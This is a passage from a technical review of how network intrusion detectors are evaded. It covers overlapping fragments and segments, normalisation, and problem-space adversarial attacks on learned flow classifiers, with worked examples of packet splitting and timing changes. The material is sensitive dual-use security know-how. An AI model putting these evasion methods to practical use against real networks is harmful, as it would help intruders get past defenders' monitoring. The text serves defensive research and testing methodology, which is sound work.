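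Keeping the list accurate is mostly manual work. Aubard and colleagues note that an organisation may have hundreds of hosts or many more, that their addresses may change, and that several operating systems can share one address. Software can do some of this work. Cisco's *IP Fragmentation Exploits*, part of the manual for a firewall that uses Snort, describes a feature that picks the policy automatically, using information the system has collected about the target.

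Unlisted hosts get a default policy, and the defaults have varied. In *Frag3 target default setting*, a user posting as Research (2015) noticed that Snort's standard configuration treated hosts as Windows machines, although the user was monitoring a Linux server. The Suricata configuration quoted in the forum thread *Documentation on host-os-policy* also treats hosts as Windows machines by default, and the person asking had found several incompatible suggestions for changing it. In their study of three-chunk sequences, Aubard and colleagues give the defaults as BSD for Suricata and Linux for Snort. Any single default will be wrong for some hosts on a network with mixed operating systems.

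The descriptions also go out of date. Cisco's *IP Defragmentation Options* offers seven policies for IP fragments. Its table of operating systems includes IRIX and VAX/VMS, which few sites still run, and has a single entry for Windows with no version number. It also assigns FreeBSD and OpenBSD to different policies, but Aubard and colleagues found that the versions they tested treated overlapping pairs identically. At least one of those assignments is probably wrong for current systems.

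The assumption that the operating system determines the result is the weakest of the three, because reassembly also depends on details that even a perfect list of operating systems would not contain. Aubard and colleagues found that OpenBSD and Solaris reassembled some IP fragments differently depending on whether the host's own firewall was switched on. FreeBSD machines with less than a gigabyte of memory gave different results from one run to the next. Linux seems to merge neighbouring TCP segments to save memory, which can change how a later segment overlaps with them and therefore which data is kept. This helps explain why rules learned from pairs of chunks often fail for three.

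Aubard and colleagues therefore recommend that configurable detectors use host-specific rules for pairs of overlapping chunks and raise an alert when more than two chunks overlap. They would also like operating systems to agree on one policy, such as always keeping the original data, so that the ambiguity disappears as people upgrade. The IPv6 ban on overlapping fragments has removed some of this ambiguity. In the tests, four small network stacks, used mostly in embedded devices, ignored every overlapping sequence, and most other implementations ignored about 80% of them.

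### One policy and an alert

Zeek once let administrators choose reassembly policies but now has a single policy, along with optional alerts about conflicting data. These alerts require no knowledge of the hosts, so they don't go out of date when someone replaces a server. However, the detector needs the earlier data to compare with the later copy. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *rexmit_inconsistency?* explained that Zeek probably discards data once the receiver has acknowledged it, in which case it can't detect a conflicting copy that arrives after the acknowledgement.

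The alerts are also noisy. According to a reply quoted by Estrada in *Fragmentation and TCP overlapping Issues*, Zeek checks for inconsistent data, not overlap alone. Even so, its documentation describes an inconsistent retransmission as "Possible evasion; usually just chud", and advises that sites with live traffic may not want to load the script that reports it, because the events can overload the system. Aubard and colleagues add that a detector with a single policy shouldn't use the reassembled data from such a sequence for anything else, such as extracting a certificate, because it can't determine which version the host received.

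In 2007 Paxson wrote that there was no consensus in favour of host-specific reassembly and that he leaned towards normalisation. His opinion carries some weight because he had helped develop both. He also found it hard to tell how commercial products handled evasion, because many claimed to resist it without giving enough detail to check. The later findings about firewalls, memory and merging strengthen the case for normalisation, at least for sites that can put a normaliser in the path of their traffic and accept its effects.

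### What is left for a learned detector

Normalisation was designed for detectors that read content, so its value to a learned detector depends on what that detector takes as input. A model that takes bytes from a reassembled stream benefits in much the same way as a signature detector, because it scores the same stream that the host receives. A model that scores each packet's payload separately benefits less, because the normaliser removes conflicting copies but doesn't join TCP segments. Data that the sender has split into small pieces therefore reaches the model still split.

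The distinction between fragments and segments matters a good deal for a detector that takes flow statistics. In the 2001 tests with small fragments, norm took in about 300,000 fragments per second and put out about 10,000 packets, so fragmentation that would have multiplied a packet count by 30 had no effect on the count after normalisation. Splitting a TCP stream into many small segments still raises the packet count, because segments that don't overlap are unambiguous and the normaliser forwards them all. When two segments conflict, it corrects the data in the second, but the second still counts as a packet.

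Normalisation makes it harder for an attacker to pad a flow with packets that the target will never accept. Without a normaliser, such packets could change the flow's statistics at no risk to the attack. A normaliser drops packets with bad checksums, and if it raises the time-to-live of packets meant to expire early, they reach the target and may interfere with the attack. The attacker can still add padding that the target accepts and ignores.

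Timing and volume remain largely under the sender's control. The normaliser may delay packets slightly while it waits for missing fragments, but it isn't designed to correct slow or irregular connections. *TANTRA* (2021) describes a test-time attack on three learned detectors that works by changing the timing of malicious traffic.

The normaliser can also change features unrelated to an attack. If it resets every time-to-live to the same value, a model that learned to use that field from unnormalised recordings will get a constant instead. Anyone who adds a normaliser to a working system would need to recheck the model's false alarm rate.

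### Should the front end solve the problem?

One could argue that ambiguous packets are no test of a classifier, since other components can resolve the ambiguity. Let $f$ be the whole process that turns packets into features, and $c$ the classifier. Suppose $p$ carries an attack that the target will accept and $q$ is harmless, but the detector's reassembly produces the same features from both, so $f(p) = f(q)$. Then $c(f(p)) = c(f(q))$ for any classifier, and no amount of training will make it flag $p$ without also flagging $q$. A failed test of this kind reveals a fault in reassembly, and whoever maintains that code or could install a normaliser should fix it.

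This is correct as far as it goes, but it covers only cases in which the features are identical. An attack that arrives in overlapping segments usually differs from a normal request in its packet count and sizes, so a classifier that takes those features has something to work with. Whether it makes good use of it is a fair question about the classifier. (Retraining a model on such traffic can be seen as an approximate substitute for a normaliser.)

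The argument also assumes that packets are normalised before they reach the detector, but many published learned detectors don't include that step. Neither Kitsune nor the general pipeline that Han and colleagues describe has a normaliser. Tests that alter the features directly, such as those in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, skip the stage where a normaliser would act, so they can't show whether one would have helped.

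A real network might still have a normaliser in front of the detector. There seems to be no published count of how many do, and the best available evidence is product documentation. Cisco's *The Inline Normalization Preprocessor*, last updated in July 2025, says that the feature works only where the device is in the traffic path, and that administrators choose which protocols it covers. A detector that receives copies of traffic from a passive tap gets no normalisation from it. Cisco firewalls with routed or transparent interfaces, however, always drop overlapping fragments, so a learned detector behind one would never receive them, while the same detector on a tap in front of it would.

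The position of the tap is therefore part of the test. Sending ambiguous packets directly to the detector measures how exposed it is without a normaliser, which is the relevant result for a passive installation. If a site has a normaliser, the tester should send the packets through it first. Any attack the detector then misses shows a weakness that normalisation did not fix.

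## Problem space and feature space

A robustness test can change the traffic itself or only the features computed from it. In 2020 Fabio Pierazzi and colleagues published a formal account of the difference and an attack on an Android malware classifier. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) later expanded the account. It applies to any classifier whose input must be a working object, such as a program, a document or a sequence of packets.

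### Objects, features and labels

The problem space $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of real objects that a system can receive, and the feature space $\mathcal{X}$ is a set of numeric vectors. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into a vector $x = \varphi(z)$, and a classifier $g$ assigns the label $g(x)$. For a detector that uses flow statistics, $z$ is the packets of one conversation, $\varphi$ (written $f$ in the discussion of normalisers) is all the processing from packet capture to the feature vector, and $g$ is the fitted decision rule.

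A feature-space attack adds a vector $\delta$ to a feature vector $x$ so that $g(x+\delta) = t$, where $t$ is the label the attacker wants, usually "harmless". The constraints $\Omega$ limit $\delta$, for example by capping the change to each feature. The features $x + \delta$ may not belong to any real object unless $\Omega$ requires them to.

A problem-space attack applies a sequence of transformations $\mathbf{T}$ to the object itself. (The bold $\mathbf{T}$ has nothing to do with $T(p)$, the target's reading of a packet sequence.) Let $f_t$ be a score that falls below zero when the classifier assigns the label $t$. The attacker then looks for

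$$\min_{\mathbf{T}} \; f_t\big(\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma,$$

where $\models$ means "satisfies" and $\Gamma$ is a set of constraints on real objects.

### Four constraints on a real change

Pierazzi and colleagues divide $\Gamma$ into four parts. One is the set of available transformations, $\mathcal{T}$, which contains the changes the attacker can make to the object. An attacker altering a digital image can set each pixel to a whole number from 0 to 255. An attacker who controls one end of a connection can delay, split or pad the packets they send, but can't rewrite the replies.

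The altered object also has to keep its function, or semantics. A set of automated tests, $\Upsilon$, checks this by comparing the results before and after the change:

$$[\![z]\!]^{\tau} = [\![\mathbf{T}(z)]\!]^{\tau} \quad \text{for every test } \tau \in \Upsilon.$$

In one earlier attack on PDF classifiers, the researchers opened the altered files on an isolated machine to check that the malicious network activity still occurred. Such tests can only establish that the tested behavior survived. For an attack on a server, the obvious test is to send the altered traffic and check whether the server still does what the attacker wanted.

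Plausibility requires that the object look genuine to someone who inspects it. The tests for this, $\Pi$, are manual and vary widely between fields. Changes to an image should be hard to see. One team that altered source code surveyed developers on whether the result seemed to be written by a person. Such a standard is harder to set for packets, because people rarely read them one by one.

The last constraint is robustness to preprocessing. Audio systems filter out noise and program analysers delete code that never runs, so an attack that relies on noise or dead code may disappear before the classifier receives the input. If $\Lambda$ is the set of expected cleaning steps, the altered object $\mathbf{T}(z)$ must satisfy $\mathbf{A}(\mathbf{T}(z)) = \mathbf{T}(z)$ for every $\mathbf{A}$ in $\Lambda$. (Cortellazzi and colleagues list "absent artifacts" among their constraints, which seems to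 be the same requirement.) A normaliser is a cleaning step for traffic, but the equation taken literally is too strict for it, because a normaliser that resets every time-to-live changes nearly all packets, including harmless ones. It is enough that the properties the attack depends on survive normalisation.

An altered flow can break these constraints in different ways. Vitorino, Praça and Maia (2023), in *SoK*, a review of realistic attacks on learned detectors, take the example of Slowloris, an attack that ties up a web server by holding many connections open. The gaps between packets in their flow range from 20 to 30 seconds, and the server closes any connection that stays silent for more than 30. They consider three altered versions, any of which might fool a classifier:

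| Shortest gap | Longest gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | 28 seconds | A working attack |
| 18 seconds | 32 seconds | A possible flow, but the server closes the connection before the late packet arrives |
| 26 seconds | 24 seconds | No such flow, since the shortest gap exceeds the longest |

The flow with gaps of up to 32 seconds fails on semantics. The last row fails earlier, because there is no object to run any of the tests on. If all three fooled the classifier, a tester who counted only the classifier's errors would report three successful attacks when only one was.

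### From features back to packets

An attacker who knows which feature vector would fool the classifier still has to find an object that produces it. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. It hardly arises for digital images, because the features are close to the pixels and the attacker can set each pixel separately. Limits on the size of a change make some sense for images, since they roughly track what a viewer would notice. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, point out that researchers have rarely examined whether these assumptions carry over to tables of security data.

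Flow statistics discard most of what is in the packets, so many different flows share the same feature vector. An attacker needs only one flow that produces the target vector, but some vectors correspond to no flow, and there is generally no formula for converting a vector into a suitable packet sequence.

In feature space, an attacker can follow the classifier's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the features lowers the score fastest. But $\varphi$, which maps packets to features, often has no gradient, because packet counts change in whole steps and a packet either belongs to an existing flow record or starts a new one. An attacker with a very precise gradient of the classifier would therefore know which features to change but not which packets to send.

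Attackers therefore have to search. They can make random changes to the object, check the result and learn which changes help, or they can start from the gradient and look for changes to the object that move its features in roughly that direction. Some combine the two. Pierazzi and colleagues note that the methods differ in effectiveness and in the time and resources they need.

### A flow of three packets

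Suppose the attacker's host sends three packets with payloads of 600, 600 and 300 bytes. The flow's features are a total of 1,500 bytes, a count of 3 and a mean of 500 bytes. A tester finds that the classifier would label the flow harmless if the mean were 250, and changes only that number. No real flow can have the resulting features, because three packets with a mean of 250 bytes total 750 bytes, not 1,500.

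The attacker can reach a mean of 250 bytes by splitting each packet in half, which gives four packets of 300 bytes and two of 150. The target still receives the same 1,500 bytes of data, but several other features change. The table assumes 40 bytes of IP and TCP headers per packet and one second between the first and last packets, before and after the change.

| Feature | Original flow | Vector the tester wrote | Flow with halved packets | Difference between the last two |
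|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total payload | 1,500 bytes | 1,500 bytes | 1,500 bytes | 0 |
| Packet count | 3 | 3 | 6 | +3 |
| Mean payload | 500 bytes | 250 bytes | 250 bytes | 0 |
| Smallest payload | 300 bytes | 300 bytes | 150 bytes | −150 bytes |
| Largest payload | 600 bytes | 600 bytes | 300 bytes | −300 bytes |
| Header bytes | 120 | 120 | 240 | +120 |
| Mean gap between packets | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | −0.3 s |

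The nonzero entries in the last column are side-effect features, which Pierazzi and colleagues write as $\eta$. They change only because the altered object must be valid. The real flow has the features $x + \delta + \eta$ instead of the $x + \delta$ that the tester wrote down.

Some of these side effects are unavoidable, since any flow with 1,500 bytes and a mean of 250 has six packets. Others depend on how the attacker divides the data. Five packets of 200 bytes and one of 500 have the same total, count and mean as the halved packets, but a different minimum and maximum. The side effects also depend on the original flow, since halving every packet adds three packets to this flow and 300 to a flow that had 300. The target may also send more acknowledgements, which would change the counts for its side of the traffic by an amount that depends on its software.

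Side effects can help or hurt the attacker, because they don't follow the gradient. Doubling the packet count, for example, could make a flow look more like a flood or more like someone typing. If the attacker starts from the strongest change that $\Omega$ allows, turning it into a real object cannot strengthen the attack. If the change barely crosses the classifier's boundary, side effects can push the flow back across it or further past it.

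Testers who edit features often try to repair the vector afterwards. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) rounds values that must be whole numbers and sorts each minimum, mean and maximum into ascending order. The tester's vector in the table violates this order, with a minimum of 300 bytes, a mean of 250 and a maximum of 600. Sorting would make the mean 300, but three packets with a mean of 300 carry 900 bytes, so the vector would still be impossible. Zaro measured how often the altered flows broke such identities, then repeated the experiment with the identities enforced.

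Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, uses a more thorough repair that enforces relations among counts, totals, minimums, means, maximums, standard deviations, rates and durations, but warns that a repaired vector may not correspond to any packet trace. It's easy to miss a constraint that involves several features at once. For example, a vector might describe three packets with a total of 1,500 bytes, a mean of 500, a minimum of 100 and a maximum of 550. The mean lies between the minimum and the maximum, and the total equals the count times the mean, but the remaining packet would have to carry 850 bytes, which is more than the maximum.

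Li also measured what happens when a defender overlooks features that depend on others. The language models in the experiment gave each flow a set of possible labels, which should include the correct one at a stated rate. When Li removed only the features that an attacker could set directly from the models' input, attacks still lowered the actual rate by 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points through features calculated from the removed ones. Once Li removed those as well, none of 180 attack attempts changed the input, but accuracy was 7 to 14 points lower than with the full set of features.

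### Two theorems

Pierazzi and colleagues proved one necessary and one sufficient condition for a problem-space attack. The necessary condition is that a feature-space attack must exist under $\Omega$, where $\Omega$ consists of the feature constraints that follow from $\Gamma$. To see why, suppose that some sequence $\mathbf{T}$ produces a valid object that fools the classifier. Subtracting the old features from the new ones gives

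$$\delta^{\dagger} = \varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) - \varphi(z).$$

Adding this vector to $x$ fools the classifier. The vector also satisfies $\Omega$, because $\Omega$ can't be stricter than the constraints it was derived from. So every successful problem-space attack gives a successful feature-space attack.

Testing in feature space is useful because searching among vectors takes much less work than building and testing real objects. If no permitted vector fools the classifier, the tester can stop without building any. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) goes further and treats a feature-space test as covering problem-space attacks too.

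The conclusion depends partly on an exhaustive search, which a tester may not have. When a gradient search on a neural network fails, it may have missed an attack. Zaro solved the search problem exactly for models built from decision trees, which removes this doubt within the limits he set.

$\Omega$ must also be broad enough to admit every change that a real object could produce, including side effects. Zaro's largest budget for a realistic attacker lets one plus the value of a typical feature grow by a factor of about 1.9. Splitting the three packets into 30 would raise one plus the packet count from 4 to 31, a factor of 7.75. If packet count is a typical feature, that flow is far outside the budget even though a host could send it. Zaro also leaves the features of the target's replies unchanged, although a real change to the packets might alter them. An exact search within these limits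 therefore can't rule out attacks outside them.

The sufficient condition adds a second requirement. A problem-space attack is guaranteed if a feature-space attack exists and every permitted feature change can also be produced by a real object:

$$\forall \delta \models \Omega, \quad \exists\, \mathbf{T}: \quad \mathbf{T}(z) \models \Gamma \;\text{ and }\; \varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta.$$

The attacker also has to know the transformations. Knowing how to change each feature by any amount without changing the others would be enough, since the attacker could then build any $\delta$ one feature at a time. Pixels in a digital image come close to allowing this.

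Flow statistics usually don't meet this condition, as the three-packet flow shows. If $\Omega$ allows a change to the mean alone, it allows a vector that no transformation can produce, so the tester can't infer from the altered vector that a real attack exists. The flow may still be open to attack, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the version with halved packets might fool the classifier.

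The condition may still hold for some of the features, and the attacker can then search only those. Timing features look like good candidates because delaying packets needn't change their sizes or number. But timing features also constrain one another, since the mean gap multiplied by the number of gaps has to equal the time between the first packet and the last.

Of the two theorems, the one that rules out real attacks requires $\Omega$ to include every change that real flows can make, and the one that guarantees a real attack requires $\Omega$ to exclude every change that they can't. An $\Omega$ containing exactly the realisable changes would satisfy both, but Pierazzi and colleagues point out that the constraints on real objects generally have no closed formula. For traffic, much of the arithmetic can be written down. It is harder to specify whether the attack would still work on the target,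 because that depends on facts about the host that the packets don't contain.

### What an attacker can touch

Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied the distinction to intrusion detection by asking which parts of the detector's pipeline an attacker could realistically reach. Their attacker already controls at least one machine in the monitored network and wants to stay undetected. They describe the attacker's power over five elements.

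| Element | What power over it means | How realistic they consider it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reading the data used to fit the detector, or adding to it | Not very, since the data is well protected or belongs to a vendor |
| Feature set | Knowing which features the detector uses | Partial knowledge is likely, full knowledge difficult |
| Detection model | Knowing the fitted model and its settings | Unlikely |
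| Oracle | Sending inputs and learning how the detector classified them | Possible in a limited form, or by buying the same product |
| Manipulation depth | Changing the traffic, or changing the features computed from it | Changing traffic is realistic, changing features is not |

Apruzzese and colleagues illustrate manipulation depth with the duration of a flow. Changing it in feature space means writing a larger number into the flow record. In problem space, the attacker has to alter the malware so that it adds delays to its communication, which makes the recorded duration longer. An attacker could edit the record directly only by controlling the component that converts traffic into features, which they consider one of the least realistic powers. They exclude attackers who can modify the detector itself, because anyone with that much control would have simpler ways to reach their goals.

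Many published attacks depend on an oracle, which lets the attacker try a change, learn whether the detector flagged it and try again. But a detector sends its alerts to an administrator, so the attacker normally gets no answer. Each attempt also adds suspicious traffic that another defence may detect. The attacker can learn something if the detector automatically blocks what it flags. The attacker can also buy the same product and experiment in private, although the target organisation may have configured its copy differently.

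In the attacks that Apruzzese and colleagues consider most realistic, the attacker changes real traffic, knows some of the features the detector uses, gets no feedback and has no access to the training data. In their survey of work up to March 2021, the attacker changed traffic in only five of the 38 listed scenarios and changed features directly in the rest. They rated one of the five, an attack on detectors in centrally programmed networks, as very realistic because the attacker needed only partial knowledge of the features. They judged another less feasible because the attacker needed feedback from the detector, though only for a few dozen attempts.

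Most researchers who change features presumably do so to simulate an attack, without supposing that an attacker could edit a flow record. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this use but ask the tester to also check that the altered sample would still be malicious, that its features agree with one another and that no value is impossible. For instance, a TCP packet can't exceed 64 kilobytes, and some programs that collect flow records cap the duration of a flow. The cap shows that $\varphi$ includes the rules of the measuring software as well as those of the network. Once a flow reaches the cap, an attacker who slows the connection further won't increase the recorded duration.

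Researchers still publish unconstrained tests, sometimes with a clear statement of what they measure. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri et al. (2026) alter flow features without checking whether any protocol would permit the result. They interpret their findings as a weakness of the model in its input space and don't claim that an attacker could generate each altered flow.

A common compromise is to edit only the features that an attacker controls. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, sorts features into those the attacker can set directly, those the attacker can influence indirectly and those outside the attacker's control. In one dataset of traffic from connected devices, the attacker can directly set only 27 of 83 features. The test changes those and freezes the rest. Li reports that no altered flow violated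 the constraints, but explains that this confirms only that the frozen features didn't change. The test doesn't require packet counts to be whole numbers, link total bytes to mean packet length or check that the attack still works, so a vector like the impossible one in the three-packet example could pass.

It is also unclear which features an attacker controls. Zaro treats the gaps between packets and the active and idle periods of a flow as controllable, and leaves TCP flags (the control bits in a segment's header) unchanged. Li freezes the gaps and active periods, and treats flags set by the sender as directly controllable. Both choices are defensible. The attacker's host decides when to send, but the gaps in a two-way flow also depend on the replies. The host can also set flags, though not freely if the connection is to keep working. The disagreement arises because an attacker controls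 packets, and a single packet contributes to many features. A tester who changes the packets doesn't have to settle it, because the tester specifies what the attacking host may send and feature extraction determines which feature values change.

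## Whether the packet taxonomy meets the requirements of a problem-space threat model

No published work seems to have checked the 1998 taxonomy against the four constraints on problem-space attacks, so most of this assessment is inference from what each field has documented. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) used the constraints to grade earlier attacks on Android classifiers. One attack only added entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions, and a check for unused permissions could remove them. Another left traces that simple checks could find without machine learning. A third may have changed what the apps did, which might explain why so many of the altered apps failed. The packet taxonomy can be graded the same way, because an attack can fool a classifier and still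 do badly on one of the constraints.

### Available transformations

The taxonomy's greatest strength is its inventory of ways a detector and a host can disagree about a packet. Ptacek and Newsham built much of the IP part from source code. They read the routines that handle incoming IP packets in the FreeBSD operating system and noted every point where the code discards a packet, 11 in the main routine and 12 in the routine for IP options. Each is a possible source of disagreement, because a detector without the same check accepts data that the host discards. They also wrote 27 scripted tests, two of which only confirmed that the detector was working. Without this inventory, someone testing learned detectors would have to assemble one from scratch.

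Not every attacker can use every item in the taxonomy. Routers often refuse to forward packets with invalid header fields, so these packets are mainly useful to an attacker on the detector's own local network. The network can also alter a packet sequence in transit, and Aubard and colleagues point out that delays and losses may change how chunks overlap.

Many entries also name a condition without specifying the operation. For example, one entry is that hosts may resolve conflicting TCP segments differently, but it doesn't specify how many bytes conflict or where in the attack they fall. Two testers could generate quite different traffic from it and report different detection rates. The nine overlap relations specify part of the operation for pairs of chunks, but for the other entries the tester still has to make these choices and publish them.

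### Preserved semantics

The 1998 tests included an early form of the semantics check. For each of the 27 tests, Ptacek and Newsham recorded whether their FreeBSD host fully and accurately reconstructed the attack string. It did in 20 and didn't in six. They marked the remaining test, which simulated disconnecting the host, as inapplicable. Those six deliver no working attack, so they can't count towards a detection rate.

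The check holds only for the host that the tester used. One of the fragmentation tests produces the complete attack string only if the host lets a newer fragment overwrite part of an older one. FreeBSD did this, but according to the same paper, Windows NT and Solaris always kept the older data. On those systems, the same packets would have delivered a request that the web server couldn't use. Packets copied from an old test may also deliver nothing to a new host. Aubard and colleagues found that current Windows and Linux systems ignored all the overlapping fragments when a single sequence contained every kind of overlap.

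Checking the delivered bytes is nearly enough for attacks that depend on content, since a server that receives the same bytes in the same order will normally process them the same way. But some attacks depend on timing or volume. In the Slowloris example from Vitorino and colleagues, a late packet stops the attack even if every byte is correct. A flood may have no meaningful content at all. Detectors without payload features are best suited to attacks such as these, so the 1998 check is weakest for a large group of learned detectors. Testing those detectors requires another measure of success, such as whether the server became unavailable.

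Ambiguous traffic is also interpreted by two machines, and the attacker may need both interpretations to be well formed, a requirement that other problem-space objects don't have. According to Aubard and colleagues, if the detector passes its version of the data up to the next protocol layer, that version has to obey the rules of the layers above, including their checksums. Otherwise it may trigger an alert or make the detector fail. If the detector ignores the overlapping chunks completely, the requirement doesn't apply.

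### Plausibility

People rarely inspect packets by hand, so the nearest equivalent of a plausibility test for traffic is whether a site's existing automatic checks would flag the packets.

The items on the list differ greatly by this standard. Retransmitted and out-of-order segments occur in normal traffic. Ptacek and Newsham thought that normal traffic often contained some of the conditions mishandled by the products they tested. Out-of-order fragments are rarer, and overlaps with conflicting data are rarer still. Zeek can be set to alert on conflicting overlaps, and it logs any fragment under 64 bytes as "weird", according to Aubard and colleagues. Such packets can therefore reveal an attack, as could the traces left by the Android attack.

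How much such alerts hurt the attacker depends on how often harmless traffic also causes them. Suppose a site carries a million flows a day. If one harmless flow in 100,000 contains a conflicting overlap, the check produces about ten false alerts a day, and an analyst can look at all of them. If the rate is one in 1,000, the check produces about a thousand, and the site will probably turn it off. The rarer items seem weak on this constraint, but it is hard to say precisely how implausible they are without a measured rate.

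### Robustness to preprocessing

A normaliser is meant to remove ambiguity, so items that rely on ambiguity should fail wherever a normaliser is present. *Network Intrusion Detection* lists 73 normalisation rules, and the prototype applied 54 of them. The table roughly matches the rules to the nine ambiguities from 1998.

| Ambiguity in the 1998 list | Matching rule in the 2001 list |
|---|---|
| The packet may expire before it reaches the target | Raise its time-to-live |
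| The packet may be too big for a later link, with a flag that forbids splitting it | Clear the flag |
| The target may reject packets that specify their own route | Remove IP options (planned or untested in 2001) |
| The target may give up on incomplete fragments sooner or later than the detector | Reassemble fragments before forwarding |
| The target may resolve overlapping fragments differently | Reassemble fragments before forwarding |
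| The target may reject packets with certain TCP options | Remove misplaced or unrecognised options |
| The target may drop packets with old timestamps | Drop them first (planned or untested in 2001) |
| The target may resolve conflicting TCP segments differently | Keep one version of the data |
| The target may not check the sequence number of a reset, a message that aborts a connection | Probe the target to find out whether the connection has closed |

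All nine have a counterpart, and only two of the counterparts were unfinished. The 2001 paper also normalises fields with no known attack, because this might block one that had been missed. An ambiguity outside the 1998 list survives. *Incompleteness of Normalization*, a section of the same paper, gives an example in which a sender marks the letter "b" in "robot" as urgent. The receiving application gets either "robot" or "root", depending on a setting that the normaliser can't observe. The paper describes this as unimportant in practice because the protocols its authors knew of keep the setting fixed for a whole connection, so a detector can follow both readings.

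Extra segments and longer delays, which don't rely on ambiguity, usually get through a normaliser.

Some devices at a site may also act as partial normalisers unintentionally. Aubard and colleagues cite earlier studies in which an unidentified device on the path, possibly a router or firewall, dropped or reassembled IP fragments. A tester therefore has to specify the path as well as the host. All nine ambiguities meet this constraint when the detector is passive and nothing on the path alters packets, but none do behind a complete normaliser.

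Pierazzi and colleagues also warn attackers against relying on features that preprocessing can easily remove, since these are usually the first to change when someone improves a model. They consider an attack stronger if it works without such features. In one study of whether a classifier could identify a program's author, for instance, the researchers left out layout features such as the choice between tabs and spaces because these are trivial to change. Conflicting overlaps seem similarly easy to remove through preprocessing.

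### Goal, knowledge and cost

Even a list that met all four constraints would not be a threat model, because a threat model also covers the attacker's knowledge, which Pierazzi and colleagues describe separately from the constraints. The taxonomy lists the attacker's actions but omits most other parts of a threat model.

The packet taxonomy doesn't specify a single attacker goal, since its three classes serve different ones. Testing a learned detector requires a more specific goal than these classes provide. The attacker may need every packet to pass unflagged or may only need to delay the first alert by an hour, and the same test results could count as success for one goal and failure for the other.

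Later papers specify what the attacker knows, but their assumptions differ. The introduction to *Network Intrusion Detection* assumes an attacker who knows that the detector exists, has its source code or can work out its algorithms, and has its database of attack profiles. That was prudent for signature detectors. For a learned detector, the equivalent assumption would give the attacker the fitted model, which Apruzzese and colleagues consider unlikely. Pierazzi and colleagues nevertheless gave their attacker perfect knowledge of the training data, features and model, because a defence shouldn't depend on keeping these secret.

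An attack on reassembly requires no knowledge of the learned model, but the attacker has to know how the target host and the detector handle overlaps. Aubard and colleagues note that an attacker can identify the host's operating system with existing tools and, if the administrator has configured the detector correctly, infer the detector's policy from that. None of the five elements in the threat model by Apruzzese and colleagues covers the target's operating system, so a threat model for this kind of test would need to add it.

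Overhead varies widely between items, and the 1998 list doesn't record it. In several of its tests, each segment carried one byte of data. With 40 bytes of IP and TCP headers per packet, that multiplies the traffic by 41. A 20-byte attack string then takes only 820 bytes, but a stolen gigabyte would take 41 gigabytes and a billion packets, so a transformation that is practical for breaking into a server may be useless for copying its files. Probing the host adds to the overhead and to the risk of discovery.

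### Three causes of a missed attack

Suppose a tester rearranges the packets of a known attack and the detector no longer flags it. The detector may have reconstructed different data than the target did, so that $D(p) \neq T(p)$. This can be called a reading failure, and it does not concern learning, unlike the other two possible failures. In a feature failure, the detector gets the data right, but the new packet arrangement changes the features so much that they no longer distinguish the attack from harmless traffic. In a classifier failure, the features still distinguish the two, but the fitted rule labels the attack harmless.

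Ptacek and Newsham drew part of this distinction. They used a model that divides a detector into components, including an event generator, which extracts events from packets, and an analysis engine, which judges those events. They remarked that complicated analysis "may provide many avenues of attack" but confined their own work to event generation. A learned detector's fitted rule is part of the analysis engine, so their work does not cover it.

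To separate the causes, a tester can first compare the detector's reassembled data with a record of what the host accepted. If the two differ, there is a reading failure. If they match, the tester can train a second classifier on the same features, with rearranged attacks in its training data, and test it on new rearranged attacks at the same false alarm rate. If the second classifier catches them, the features were informative and the original classifier was at fault. If it misses them, the features may be uninformative, but the second classifier may also be a poor model or have had too few examples, so the evidence for a feature failure is always less conclusive.

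Some learned detectors don't reassemble anything, so $D(p)$ is undefined for them. They can still count packets that the target never accepted. This seems closest to a reading failure, because the detector and the target differ in which packets they treat as part of the conversation.

### Applying the distinction

Suppose an attacker sends overlapping fragments to a detector whose classifier sees only the reassembled bytes. If the detector resolves the overlap as the target does, the classifier's input doesn't change. If the detector keeps only harmless data, no classifier could do better, as discussed under normalisation. Neither result measures the classifier's robustness, although the detection rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100% depending on the host.

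Between these extremes, the detector may end up with a slightly damaged copy of the attack. Suppose two bytes out of 500 are wrong. A signature that includes those bytes no longer matches. A classifier that uses the frequency of each byte value may well still flag the request, because at most 0.4% of the bytes in its input have changed. The detector has misread the traffic in both cases, but whether the attack gets past the classifier depends on how well it tolerates the errors. Partial overlaps are therefore a more informative test of this type of detector than complete substitution.

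**Ordinary fragmentation and a flow classifier.** Suppose an attack consists of ten IP packets with 1,200 bytes of data each, and a router splits every packet into three equal fragments. Nothing is ambiguous, and the target receives the same data. The features depend on how the metering software treats fragments:

| What the meter does | Packet count | Total data | Mean size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassembles fragments first | 10 | 12,000 bytes | 1,200 bytes |
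| Counts every fragment | 30 | 12,000 bytes | 400 bytes |
| Discards fragments without port numbers | 10 | 4,000 bytes | 400 bytes |

If the meter reassembles the fragments first, the classifier receives its original input and the test has no effect. If the meter counts every fragment, a missed attack is a failure of the features or the classifier, and retraining could help to show which. If the meter discards two out of three fragments, it loses most of the flow before the classifier receives anything, and the meter needs to be fixed. Reporting only that fragmentation lowered the detection rate does not distinguish between the last two cases.

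A target that receives the same TCP segment twice ignores the second copy, but Kitsune's feature extractor counts both. If the stored values for a stream are equivalent to ten packets with a mean size of 500 bytes, a duplicate of a 1,000-byte packet raises the mean to $6{,}000/11 \approx 545$ bytes. If they are equivalent to 100 packets, the mean rises only to about 505. The same duplicate therefore has more influence when the connection is quieter or the statistics decay faster.

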